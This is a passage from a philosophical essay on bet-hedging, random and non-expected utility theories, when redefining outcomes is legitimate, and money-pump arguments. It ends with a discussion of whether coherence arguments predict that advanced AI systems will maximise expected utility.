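over the gamble's possible results y is zero. When half the population gambles and half takes x, the population average is (y + x)/2, so this fraction is proportional to the difference in relative fitness between a gambler and a safe player.

L scores 0 and M scores about −0.07 when measured against a safe payoff of 3, so L is better. Mixing in N raises the relevant safe payoff to about 6.1. Three offspring is now a poor result too, so falling to 1.5 matters less, while the chance of 20 still matters a lot. Against 6.1, L scores −0.34 and M scores −0.32, so M is better.

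This violation is milder than a preference for a stochastically dominated gamble. The fraction rises with y, so the median agent respects dominance among shared gambles. Its preferences also satisfy betweenness, which *Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2020) describes as a well-known generalisation of expected utility. If an agent with such preferences prefers one lottery to another, it ranks every mixture of the two strictly between them, so it never prefers a mixture to both lotteries.

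The median agent also never has to choose directly between the two mixtures, because Heller and Nehama's model offers only one risky option at a time. The result is a pattern across three separate choices, each between a gamble and a sure payoff, and no fixed utility function fits all three. Heller and Nehama leave open how a population should choose among several risky options.

### A utility function drawn for each choice

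Each individual could have the whole distribution of attitudes to risk and draw a new attitude from it for every choice, instead of keeping one for life. If every member draws its own ρ uniformly between 0 and 2, half of them gamble in the running example, as before. Economists call this model random expected utility.

In *Random Expected Utility*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) showed that such an agent can produce a set of choice frequencies if and only if the frequencies meet four conditions. The first is that adding lotteries to those on offer never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. The second is that the agent never chooses a lottery that is merely a mixture of others on offer. The third is a form of independence, under which mixing every option with the same further lottery leaves the frequencies unchanged. The fourth is a continuity condition.

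Suppose such an agent can choose the safe option, the gamble or a coin toss between them. Whatever utility function it draws, it ranks the coin toss between the other two, so it never chooses the toss unless it is indifferent between the two options. It still gambles half the time, because half the time it draws a utility function that favours the gamble. Heller and Nehama contrast this agent with an individual that deliberately randomises in the best proportion, and so strictly prefers the mixture to either option.

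Sadowski and Sarver (2026), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Updating Risk and Ambiguity Preferences*, defend deliberate randomising. In their model, individuals also make hidden preparations that affect how well a choice turns out. An animal might, for instance, put on fat before a long foraging trip. An animal that randomises early can match its preparations to its choice, but one that relies on a later, external coin toss must prepare without knowing the result. They conclude that individuals may strictly prefer their own randomising to an external source of chance. An inborn attitude to risk would allow the same preparation, so this argument is no reason to favour individual randomising over a population with varied attitudes to risk.

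An agent that redraws its utility function before each choice maximises expected utility within each choice but not across choices. Suppose it first chooses between 1 offspring for certain and the gamble on 4 or 1/4, and later between the same gamble and 1.5 for certain. About one time in seven, it takes the certain 1 over the gamble and then the gamble over the certain 1.5. No agent with a single utility function that prefers more offspring to fewer could make both choices.

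If attitudes are fixed at birth, by contrast, each individual chooses consistently and attitudes vary only between individuals. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility*, calls these two cases the individual and population interpretations of random choice. Both give the same growth in Heller and Nehama's model, where each animal chooses once and dies, so distinguishing them would require repeated choices by the same animal.

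A population's choice frequencies cannot establish that any of its members maximise expected utility. Lin's earlier paper constructs a population whose choice frequencies satisfy all of Gul and Pesendorfer's conditions, although no member maximises expected utility. If the frequencies break any of the conditions, however, some members are not expected-utility maximisers.

Heller and Nehama say that random expected utility can also implement the optimal distribution. This is true of the simple spread, but the exactly optimal distribution includes the median agent, whose preferences do not fit expected utility. For any single safe payoff x, a different population, made up only of utility maximisers, can reach the exact optimum. Its members have utility −1/(y + c), where c varies between individuals and exceeds any given value k for a share x/(x + k) of them. The share with c above 2 must therefore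 be a third when the safe payoff is 1 and a half when it is 2, so one fixed population cannot suit both.

Lin (2026) proves that the frequencies with which expected-utility maximisers choose one fixed lottery over each alternative determine the distribution of their utilities. The proof uses a fixed lottery in which every prize has some chance, but a similar argument works for a sure payoff. Therefore, no population of expected-utility maximisers, ordered or not, is exactly optimal for every gamble and every safe payoff.

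## When redefining outcomes is legitimate and when it is empty

Bet-hedging fits expected-utility theory if outcomes are redefined as lineage growth or relative fitness. Philosophers have long disagreed about when such redefinition is legitimate, mostly using examples about people.

Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, gives a simple version of the choices that Allais used against the independence axiom. One ticket is drawn from a box of 34 numbered tickets. One option pays £2,400 whichever ticket is drawn. The other pays nothing if ticket 1 is drawn and £2,500 otherwise. Many people choose the sure £2,400, but switch to the other option when 66 tickets that pay nothing under either option are added to the box. As in the common-ratio test, the second choice is the first one mixed with a chance of nothing, so switching violates independence.

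The switch becomes consistent with the axiom if missing a sure £2,400 is disappointing. Someone who draws ticket 1 in the first choice then gets "£0 plus disappointment". In the second choice they get only £0, since they would probably have won nothing anyway. The second choice no longer contains the first, so independence does not apply. This defence depends on the disappointment being real, which we could test. If the money went to a charity and the chooser never learned the result, they could not be disappointed, so the switch should disappear.

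### Broome's rule

If there is no limit on redefining outcomes, any choice can be defended as rational. The philosopher John Broome, who raised this worry in 1991, imagined a man called Maurice who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice explains that cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but that it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. If "home" and "home as a coward" are different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular.

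Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a less sympathetic case. Herb wants only a high return, yet he prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He can remove the cycle in the same way, by treating "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as different outcomes. Since this works for every cycle, transitivity would not rule out any preferences if such redefinition were always allowed.

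Under Broome's rule, we may distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Maurice may therefore count staying at home as two different outcomes, because cowardice makes one of them worse. Herb can't do the same with owning a Fiat share, because the share yields the same return whatever he turned down for it.

In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) explains that Broome's rule conflicts with a view associated with David Hume, on which rationality only requires an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another. The rule condemns some preferences on their own. Mamou would keep Hume's view by assuming that the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent, and would leave it to a separate theory to say which descriptions are acceptable.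 Filipović replies that Herb does find the alternative relevant, so this assumption does not rule out his preferences. More generally, Filipović argues that limits based on the agent's own interests permit almost anything, while limits from outside require a further theory of which preferences are rational.

Evolutionary biology has its own outside standard, under which a difference between two outcomes can count if it affects how common the animal's type becomes. Four offspring add more to a type's share of the population when the average is 2.5 than when it is 4, but the side of the river they hatched on does not affect that share. This standard concerns what selection favours, not what is rational, so it cannot replace Broome's, but it does stop us from distinguishing outcomes just to save a theory.

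### Pettigrew and Buchak on attitudes to risk

Disappointment is at least a feeling. A harder case is an agent that feels nothing in particular but gives extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, holds that such an agent can be rational and that expected-utility theory cannot describe it. In her theory, a gamble with two possible results is worth

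u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)),

where p is the chance of the better result and the function r expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious. With utility equal to own offspring, such an agent values an even chance of 4 or 1/4 at 0.25 + 0.25 × 3.75, or about 1.19, instead of 2.125.

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's allows. He assigns utility to a result together with the act that produced it. In the example, he would multiply the utility of the gamble's better result by r(½)/½ = 0.5 and the utility of its worse result by (1 − r(½))/½ = 1.5. Four offspring from the gamble then have a utility of 2, compared with 4 if they were certain, and a quarter of an offspring from the gamble has a utility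 of 0.375. The ordinary average of 2 and 0.375 is 1.19, the same value that Buchak's formula gives.

Buchak objected that attaching utility to acts confuses means with ends. In the blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), Pettigrew answers that people already care about how a result comes about. Following Bernard Williams, he points out that someone may reasonably think a prisoner's death is worse if they kill the prisoner themselves than if a firing squad does. He also avoids the emptiness problem, because the agent's attitude to risk fixes the multipliers in advance. His version rules out exactly the preferences that Buchak's theory rules out.

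Buchak grants that last point but argues that the new utilities make no sense. Adding 4 to the original utility of every result changes no choices, since only differences in utility matter. But the better result of the gamble then has a new utility of 0.5 × 8 = 4, and the worse one has 1.5 × 4.25, or about 6.4. The worse result now ranks higher, so we cannot use these numbers to tell which result the agent would rather have. She concludes that Pettigrew's utility is a muddle of two separate attitudes.

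Combining two attitudes in one function is not always a mistake. Alaoui and Penta's *What's in a u?* (2025) shows that an ordinary utility function for money can combine how much someone values each extra pound with how much they dislike risk itself. In principle, one could separate the two by finding how much of a second good the person would exchange for money when no risk is involved. But these agents obey independence, so separating the two doesn't explain the Allais choices. Buchak's objection to Pettigrew still seems right to me as a criticism of his explanation, because his description doesn't identify anything the agent wants. But I don't think it shows that the description is empty, since the description could be false.

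### Four tests

These disputes suggest four questions to ask of any redefined outcome:

- Can we describe the outcome without naming the choice that led to it?
- Does the utility function stay the same when the menu of options or the population changes?
- Would some possible behaviour refute the description?
- Does the quantity help to cause the behaviour?

If a redefined outcome mentions the choice itself, the redefinition may be empty, though Williams's example shows that an agent can care about its own acts. A stable utility function lets us use one choice to predict another. A redefinition should also be open to refutation, which Herb's excuse is not. Requiring a cause matters only if we want utility to explain choices and not just summarise them. Stefánsson reports the objection that we often want to say someone chose an option because it had the highest expected utility, which requires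 a utility that exists independently of the choice.

| Outcome | Describable without the choice? | Same utility function? | Refutable? | Helps to cause the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own offspring | Yes | No, if it must match selection | Yes | Plausibly |
| Lineage growth | Yes | Yes, in large populations | Yes | Only through past selection |
| Relative fitness | Yes | Disputed | Yes, but not at the best policy | Through selection, doubtfully in the animal |
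| Having acted as one did | No | Only trivially | No | Rarely |

### Own offspring

Anyone can count an animal's young without knowing what the animal chose. The number can also plausibly influence behaviour, since parents respond to their young and to the food their young eat.

Selection favours different utility functions for independent and correlated risks. If one function must cover both, no animal that prefers more offspring to fewer will choose Robson's private gamble on 8.5 or 1 over the shared gamble on 9 or 1. But selection favours choosing the private gamble, so the single-function description has content and bet-hedging refutes it. We could save the description by letting the utility function change with the kind of risk, but the function would then depend on whether relatives share the result as well as on the number of offspring.

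### Lineage growth

Counting a lineage's members in two successive generations gives its growth factor, whatever policy they followed. Different policies can also lead to the same outcome. In Grafen's example, mothers who divide their effort between wet-year and dry-year offspring have the same growth factor as mothers who toss a coin and produce only one kind, so a utility function over growth has to rank the two policies equally. Under Pettigrew's scheme, by contrast, no two acts share an outcome.

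Maximising expected log growth also rules out many possible behaviours. In the running example, exactly half the lineage must take the risk. If the chance of a good year changes, the required share changes with it, and we have no free parameter to adjust. In practice the test is less precise, because selection may take hundreds of generations to separate the best share from a nearby one.

Most of this content comes from the logarithm. If any increasing utility function over growth were allowed, every share of risk-takers above zero would fit one. For instance, a share of 22% fits a utility of minus one divided by the growth factor. Even that looser description is not empty, because the same function predicts a share of 30% when good years have a 60% chance. But a lineage has no tastes that could justify choosing this function. In a large population, a lasting share of 22% would be evidence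 that the model's payoffs or odds were wrong.

A lineage's growth factor next year cannot affect what a seed does this year. Past growth causally explains why a rule for staying dormant is common among the seeds that now exist, but it does not show that any seed pursues growth.

### Relative fitness

We can calculate an animal's relative fitness by counting its own young and the population's, without knowing which option the animal took. The claim that an animal maximises relative fitness could also be shown false in most populations. For instance, where three quarters of the animals gamble, an animal that gambles too is not maximising its relative fitness.

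At the even split, however, the two options tie, so no individual's behaviour can be evidence against the description, though the population's can. In Robson's example, the description fails if lineages can take only pure policies. This failure counts in its favour here, because an empty description would have fitted this case too.

Relative success clearly matters to selection, but it probably does not guide the animal's behaviour, since, as Okasha objected, most organisms could not keep track of it.

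### Having acted as one did

Suppose we assign a utility of 1 to "having tossed a fair coin between the two options" and 0 to everything else. A bet-hedger that tosses a fair coin then maximises expected utility. So does a lineage in which nobody gambles, if we assign the 1 to "having played safe" instead. We can keep the same utility function across menus by listing the favoured act for every possible menu, but knowing one entry in the list doesn't help us predict the next.

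The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that any behaviour can fit expected-utility theory and thinks this is as it should be, since one can always imagine an agent whose only goal is to display that behaviour. This is a fair defence of the framework. It offers no help to someone who claims that evolution produces expected-utility maximisers, because the claim would then be true whatever evolution produced. (Utility functions over an agent's whole history, which come up in the debate about AI, allow the same move.)

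Some agents do have such goals. A person can care about having kept a promise, and we can find evidence of this apart from the act itself. They may feel guilty after breaking one, or refuse to let somebody else produce the same result for them. We have no comparable evidence that a dormant seed values having stayed dormant.

### A third option

The hardest question the four tests raise is whether relative fitness has a stable utility function. Suppose the animals in the running example gain a third option, the contrary option, which yields 1/4 in years when the risky option yields 4, and 4 in years when the risky option yields 1/4. The best policy is now to split the lineage evenly between the risky and contrary options. The average is (4 + 0.25)/2 = 2.125 in both kinds of year, so the lineage more than doubles every generation.

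| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | Half safe, half risky | Half risky, half contrary |
| Average in a good year | 2.5 | 2.125 |
| Average in a bad year | 0.625 | 2.125 |
| Expected relative fitness, safe | 1 | 0.47 |
| Expected relative fitness, risky | 1 | 1 |

The safe option still gives 1 offspring, but that is now less than half the average every year. Its expected relative fitness falls to 1/2.125, or 0.47, while the risky option's stays at 1. Adding the new option has turned a tie between the two old ones into a clear preference, although neither payoff has changed.

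With other numbers, the preference reverses. If the safe option gives 2.2 offspring, everyone should play safe, and the risky option has an expected relative fitness of only 0.97. If we add a contrary option that gives 1/4 in good years and 6 in bad ones, the best policy divides the lineage almost evenly between risky and contrary. The expected relative fitness of the safe option then falls to 0.87, compared with 1 for the risky option.

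If outcomes are an animal's own offspring, ranking lotteries by relative fitness violates an assumption that comes before the independence axiom, namely that an agent ranks two lotteries the same way whatever else is on offer. A defender of relative fitness can reply that the lotteries have changed, because one offspring is a smaller part of the next generation when the average number of offspring is higher. The utility function has not changed, since utility still equals relative fitness.

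The defender can also show that the menu itself makes no difference. Suppose only one animal in the old population discovers the contrary option. The option's expected relative fitness is ½ × 0.25/2.5 + ½ × 4/0.625 = 3.25, so the animal should take it. But safe and risky still tie at 1, because one animal barely affects the average. In an example by the economist Amartya Sen, which Mamou retells, a guest prefers a big apple to an orange and an orange to a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the choice is between the two apples. The menu directly changes the value of the guest's options, whereas in the evolutionary case a new option changes the value of the others only if it changes what the rest of the population does.

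A critic can answer that the utility function stays fixed only because the changes are now included in the outcomes. If we describe an outcome as a number of offspring in a given kind of year, the utility of one offspring was 0.4 in good years and 1.6 in bad ones, and is now 0.47 in both. Dividing by the average is also formally similar to Pettigrew's approach, since both multiply the original utility by a factor that turns a different criterion into an expected utility.

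The critic also objects that the explanation is circular. To calculate an animal's relative fitness in the new population, we need the population averages, and to calculate those we first had to work out the best policy for the lineage. Every option that this policy uses then has an expected relative fitness of exactly 1. The animals' preferences are therefore derived from the best policy and cannot have produced it.

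The similarity to Pettigrew's method matters less than the circularity. His factors depend on what else the same gamble might have given the agent, whereas a biologist can measure the population average without knowing anything about the animal's options. Dividing a single animal's outcomes by its population's measured averages is therefore a harmless use of context, and it yields predictions that could turn out false. But the critic is right to reject the larger claim that such preferences explain the whole population's policy. They can show that the even split is an equilibrium, but we have to recalculate them from the population's behaviour whenever a new option spreads.

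Lineage growth rates do not have to be recalculated in this way when the contrary option is added. An even split between safe and risky still has a growth rate of 1.25, and playing safe still has a rate of 1. The new option adds policies, the best of which has a rate of 2.125, but does not change the ranking of the old ones.

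## Whether a bet-hedger can be exploited

A common reason for obeying the axioms of expected-utility theory is that an agent that breaks them is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses such trades to defend completeness, transitivity and independence, and Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines attempts to predict the behaviour of advanced AI from such arguments. If outcomes are an individual's own offspring, bet-hedging violates independence, so it seems that a trader could exploit a bet-hedger.

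### The pump, step by step

Gustafsson's example is a person who prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Together, these preferences violate independence, as in the common-ratio test.

Suppose this person holds the one-in-three chance of $3 million, and that it comes in two stages. There is a draw with a two-thirds chance of success and, if it succeeds, a coin toss for the $3 million. A trader announces two offers in advance:

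1. Before the draw, the person can pay $10 to make the trader go away, and then keeps the draw and the coin toss.
2. If the person has not paid and the draw succeeds, they can swap the coin toss for $1 million, free of charge.

After a successful draw, the person would take the million, since they prefer it to an even chance of $3 million. They foresee this, so they know that not paying the $10 would leave them with a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They prefer the one-in-three chance of $3 million, so they pay, provided the difference is worth more than $10 to them. But they could have kept that same chance for free by refusing both offers, so they end up $10 worse off than if they had refused, however the draw and the coin toss turn out.

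The pump relies on two conditions. The first is that the agent carries out its plans. The second is that it ignores branches that can no longer occur, so after a successful draw it no longer matters to the agent that the draw might have failed. Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent meeting both conditions must obey independence. *On The Independence Axiom*, the 2026 forum essay that accused growth-rate maximisers of violating the axiom, recommends keeping the first condition and dropping the second.

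### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

A naive chooser picks the plan with the best overall prospect, without asking whether it will stick to it. In the example, it refuses to pay the $10 because it intends to keep the coin toss, and then it takes the million anyway. It pays nothing but ends up with the prospect it liked less. A trader can also take its money if it starts with the two-in-three chance of $1 million. It will pay $10 to exchange this for the one-in-three chance of $3 million and, if the draw succeeds, another $10 to exchange the coin toss for the million. It ends up with the same prospect it started with, minus $20 if the draw succeeds and $10 if it fails.

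A sophisticated chooser predicts its own later choices, working backwards from the last one. It refuses to start that round trip because it foresees where it would end. But it still pays the $10 to send the trader away.

A resolute chooser, which Edward McClennen described in 1990, picks the best plan for the whole decision tree and follows it even where it would otherwise prefer to deviate. It refuses both offers and keeps its chance of $3 million without paying anything.

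The 2026 essay at first claimed that sophisticated choosers are immune to money pumps too, because they never make a plan that they later abandon. A commenter objected that, on the usual definition, an agent is money-pumped if it knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free. The writer conceded the point, and the $10 fee shows why the commenter was right.

Another commenter proposed a much larger pump. A driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $100 on reaching town. A sophisticated traveller knows that it won't want to pay once safe, so it would give almost everything it has for a contract that rewards it for paying. A trader sells it that contract, then offers a slightly larger reward for not paying, then sells a remedy for that, and so on. This works only if the traveller thinks each new offer very unlikely,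 however many have come before. A further commenter pointed out that any agent, including one that maximises expected utility, loses repeatedly if it keeps being wrong. The pump's proposer then agreed that the traveller would pay at most a few times.

### The case against resolute choice

After a successful draw, a resolute person turns down $1 million and takes a coin toss they like less. Gustafsson considers six accounts of how someone could do this and rejects them all as answers to money pumps.

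If the person still prefers the million, they are acting against their preference at the moment of choice. The plan made sense at the start because it led to a better prospect than the alternatives they had then, but it no longer serves their ends once they have a better alternative. In a forum reply about a similar case, Gustafsson writes that what an agent could have chosen earlier should not concern it now.

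Alternatively, the person might change their preferences when they adopt the plan. That would protect their money, but they would be conceding that their original preferences were a problem. Or adopting the plan might make it impossible to deviate, as the ropes did for Odysseus when he sailed past the Sirens. But the person would then have an option at the start that was not in the original tree, and that option could be made too expensive to be worth taking.

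The person might also care about sticking to plans. Gustafsson answers that a final outcome should already include everything the agent cares about, so this concern would have to make "the coin toss, as planned" a different outcome from "the coin toss". Under his rule, which is close to Broome's, two outcomes are the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He thinks rationality requires indifference here, because having made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it. The mildest form of resolution, following a plan unless one prefers to depart from it, doesn't help someone who prefers the million.

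The essay's writer replied that a growth-rate maximiser escapes these objections, because its preference concerns its whole future path and never changes. This is true of an agent that maximises expected log growth, but such an agent doesn't need to be resolute, because its best bet in each round is the same whether it plans the whole sequence in advance or decides afresh every time. Another commenter noted that the essay needed a case in which a fresh decision would depart from the plan.

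Mark Machina gave a more persuasive example of caring about a closed branch. A mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than just give the treat to either child. If the coin favours Abigail, the mother does not want to give the treat to Benjamin instead, although she was indifferent between the children beforehand. Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from her getting it unfairly, so the mother does not need to consider what might have happened.

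### Pumping a lineage of coin-tossers

A bet-hedger seems vulnerable to the same money pump. When the safe option gives 1.05 offspring, always playing safe beats always taking the risk, but having each individual toss its own coin beats both, with a growth rate of about 1.28.

A trader could then offer the safe option to every member whose coin had come up "risky". If they all accepted, the lineage would grow by only 1.05 per generation. Keeping the trader away would then be worth up to 18% of the lineage's offspring, since 82% of 1.28 is 1.05.

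But the lineage can let the trader come and then refuse the offer, even if it is not resolute. In Gustafsson's example, a successful draw rules out the branch on which the draw fails, whereas in the lineage, the coins that came up "safe" belong to relatives who are actually playing safe. The value of having some gamblers depends on these relatives, who are part of the present situation. The ranking of always-safe above always-risky compares two uniform lineages, so it does not imply that the gamblers in a mixed lineage should switch.

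### A fee for the risky option

Suppose the safe option again gives 1 offspring, and the lineage is evenly split between the safe and risky options. A trader offers a member whose coin came up "safe" the risky option in exchange for a tenth of the resulting offspring. If the member accepts, it will have 3.6 offspring in a good year and 0.225 in a bad one.

If the member maximises its own expected offspring, it should accept, because it gets 1.91 on average instead of 1. It should accept even if it must give up as much as 53% of the offspring. If it maximises relative fitness, it should refuse to give up any, because the two options are equally good before it gives anything up.

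If every member that was going to play safe accepts, the whole lineage gambles and half its members pay the fee. The lineage then multiplies by 3.8 in good years and by about 0.24 in bad ones, so its long-run growth rate falls from 1.25 to 0.95. After ten generations, a lineage that refused would typically be about 16 times as large as one that accepted.

| Measure | Without the trade | With the trade | Result |
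|---|---|---|---|
| One member's expected offspring | 1 | 1.91 | Gain |
| One member's expected relative fitness, if it alone accepts | 1 | 0.90 | Loss |
| Lineage's average growth factor, if all accept | 1.56 | 2.02 | Gain |
| Lineage's long-run growth rate, if all accept | 1.25 | 0.95 | Loss |

Neither loss is a sure loss within one generation, because in a good year both the member and the lineage gain from the trade. Over many generations, a lineage that accepts the trade will almost certainly fall behind. The trade is therefore a bad bet for the lineage, though a good one for a member that counts only its own young, but it is not a money pump.

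But caring about relative fitness does not protect a whole population from sure losses. Suppose everyone is playing safe. A single member that switched to the risky option would have an expected relative fitness of 2.125, so each member would give up a tenth of its offspring to switch. Once they have all switched, a single member that returned to the safe option would again have an expected relative fitness of about 2, so each would give up another tenth to go back. Everyone is then playing safe again, but leaves 0.81 offspring instead of 1 in every kind of year.

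This apparent money pump works only because each member expects the others to stay as they are. A member that foresaw everyone else switching to the risky option would refuse to switch. The members' preferences also conflict, since each wants a larger share of the next generation at the others' expense. Gustafsson makes a similar point about the prisoner's dilemma, in which two rational players can both end up worse off than necessary because their preferences conflict. A money pump, by contrast, exploits a single agent whose preferences stay the same throughout. The population's loss is therefore not evidence that any member's preferences are inconsistent.

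### Dominated gambles and sure losses

In Robson's example, selection favours a private gamble on 8.5 offspring or 1 over a shared gamble on 9 or 1, even though the shared gamble stochastically dominates the private one. A trader who charged bet-hedgers to swap the shared gamble for the private one would not be certain to profit. Dominance here concerns only the chance of reaching each number of offspring, and the two gambles depend on different coins, so the private gamble can yield 8.5 when the shared one yields 1.

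The swap has four equally likely outcomes. If both coins land well, the individual loses half an offspring. If only the shared coin lands well, it loses eight. If both land badly, the swap makes no difference. If only the private coin lands well, the individual gains 7.5. In a bad environment, the dominated gamble can therefore yield many more offspring, even after a small fee.

The trader is effectively selling insurance. If a whole lineage makes the swap, the trader gains 4.25 offspring per member in years when the shared gamble yields 9 and loses 3.75 in years when it yields 1. On average, the trader gains 0.25 offspring per member, before any fee, for taking on the lineage's shared risk.

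To create a true money pump, the trader needs a second private gamble, on 9 or 1, that depends on the same coin as the private gamble on 8.5 or 1. The new gamble is never worse than the one on 8.5 and sometimes better, so a bet-hedger would pay to upgrade. If it then swapped the new gamble for the shared gamble on 9 or 1 at no charge, it would be back where it began, minus two fees.

Whether the bet-hedger makes that last swap depends on what counts as an outcome. If outcomes are its own offspring, the private and shared gambles on 9 or 1 are the same lottery, so it must be indifferent between them and the trader can complete the cycle. If outcomes are lineage growth, the private gamble on 9 or 1 is worth 5, the private gamble on 8.5 or 1 is worth 4.75, and the shared gamble is worth 3. The bet-hedger then refuses to swap the gamble worth 5 for the one worth 3, so the trader cannot complete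 the cycle.

Dominance also matters to the money-pump argument. The pump for independence described above works only against an agent that reverses its preference when the options are mixed with something else. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* explains that the versions of independence needed for the standard axioms require notably stronger assumptions. One of these, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, is that making one possible result of a lottery worse makes the whole lottery worse. If outcomes are numbers of offspring, a bet-hedger that takes 8.5 or 1 over 9 or 1 violates this assumption. Gustafsson can reply that a final outcome must include everything the agent cares about, and that a bet-hedger evidently cares about more than its own offspring. But then the argument for independence requires first settling what counts as an outcome.

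### Choosing whole policies

One commenter on the 2026 essay argued that an agent following a good policy may seem to violate independence in particular choices but still obeys it when choosing between policies. Such an agent has a utility function, though not over the outcomes of single acts. This is true of a lineage ranked by expected log growth, whose utility function is defined over growth factors.

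A good policy is not always one that an agent would follow. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* distinguishes plans that an agent could rationally settle on in advance, if it were sure to follow them, from plans that it could rationally carry out at every step.

For the lineage as a whole, the best plan made before a forecast is still the best choice after it. Suppose that each year all members see a forecast of either a 60% or a 40% chance of a good year. The best plan made beforehand is for two thirds of the lineage to gamble after the better forecast and one third after the worse one. A lineage that waited for the forecast would choose the same shares, because expected log growth under one forecast does not depend on what the lineage would have done under the other.

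An individual animal might endorse the coin toss as a rule for its whole lineage. But once its own coin has come up "safe", it has a reason to pay the trader's fee and gamble, because doing so gives it more expected offspring even after the fee.

Another commenter objected that resolute choice requires a time at which the agent fixes its strategy. Textbook problems have one because they begin when the game does, but most real agents are already partway through the game. An individual that cares about its own offspring may choose differently before and after its coin lands, and it needs a further reason to treat the earlier choice as binding.

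Inheritance protects a dormant seed from exploitation by fixing its chance of sprouting before the season begins. An animal that can weigh up a trader's offer lacks this protection. It will refuse the fee only if it still cares about its lineage or its relative success when the offer arrives.

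## Whether redefinition empties coherence arguments about AI

Stephen Omohundro sketched the coherence argument about AI in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. They argued that an agent that does not maximise expected utility is open to exploitation, and that a sufficiently capable AI system will leave no such opening and will therefore act as an expected-utility maximiser. The argument matters because many people think a powerful maximiser would be dangerous if its goal were even slightly wrong.

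Bales divides the argument into three premises:

1. A trader can lead any agent that violates the axioms through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss.
2. Advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that an AI system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps us to predict what it will do.

The first two premises, together with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, imply that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. The third makes that conclusion useful. Bales rejects all three. Bet-hedging is a good test of them because selection favours it and whether it satisfies the axioms depends on what counts as an outcome.

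### Axioms without a money pump

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest thing, which Bales takes from Gustafsson, is the example of an agent that will pay a penny to avoid some outcome whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. The agent gets something for its penny, so it suffers no guaranteed loss. Bales doubts that capable AI would always avoid such bargains. A system designed to promote wellbeing might, for example, treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay to avoid any chance of it.

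A lineage that maximises expected log growth treats extinction the same way, since it would give up a fixed amount of growth to remove even the smallest chance of dying out.

Completeness is more controversial. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley, whose argument Bales discusses, denied that the usually cited theorems establish the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies which preferences fit a utility function, but it does not involve trades or losses. Dutch-book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps connect the axioms to losses, but they rest on disputable assumptions, and his pumps for the other axioms assume completeness.

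Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is a person who prefers neither a Fabergé egg to a lost wedding album nor the album to the egg. Adding a dollar to the egg does not make them prefer it, as it would if they were indifferent. A trader might therefore persuade them to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, which loses them the dollar. But they can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Since they don't prefer the egg to the album, this rule does not require them to act against any preference. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness still works for his purpose of predicting behaviour.

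A bet-hedger seems to have a similar gap in its preferences if we describe its options only by how many offspring it has. A coin flip between 9 and 1 offspring is worth as much to its lineage as a certain 5 if each member flips its own coin, but only as much as a certain 3 if one flip applies to them all. A certain 4 and a certain 4.5 both lie between these values, so adding half an offspring to the certain option doesn't settle the choice. Here the gap exists only because the description leaves out whether the members share a flip, and specifying that removes it.

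### Why capable systems might stay exploitable

The case for the second premise is that developers, market competition and AI systems themselves will all push strongly towards competent AI, and that being exploitable makes a system less competent. Bales points out that successful institutions are often exploitable in the relevant sense. A company board of three that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Boards face strong competition and still use majority voting, so either the inconsistency does them little harm or the benefits of voting outweigh the harm.

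An agent with inconsistent preferences can be money-pumped only by someone who knows about those preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods involved. Such a person could often cheat a consistent agent too, by lying to it, threatening it or knowing more about the market.

Immunity also has drawbacks. Developers could instead put the effort into improving the system's financial reasoning, for instance. Maximising expected utility exactly is computationally intractable if the system describes the world in fine detail. An AI system that designs its own successor may also have a reason to keep an inconsistency. If its preferences are circular, a consistent successor must lack one of them, and may spend resources on something the original system does not want.

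Bales therefore accepts only a weaker premise, that selection and design will push AI systems towards expected-utility maximisation, especially in situations they meet often or where exploitation is a serious risk. But bet-hedging shows that selection can push individuals away from maximising expected utility if outcomes are defined as the number of offspring each individual has. So we can't say that competitive pressure will make a system coherent until we know which outcomes its coherence is defined over.

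### A utility function for any behaviour

The best-known objection to the third premise comes from Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, which first appeared in 2018. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after every possible history of the world. We can then define a utility function over histories and actions:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

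Any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches on the floor, maximises expected utility if the utility function assigns one unit to each step on which the agent follows its policy. Over 100 steps, an agent that always follows the policy collects 100 units, and one that ever departs from it collects fewer.

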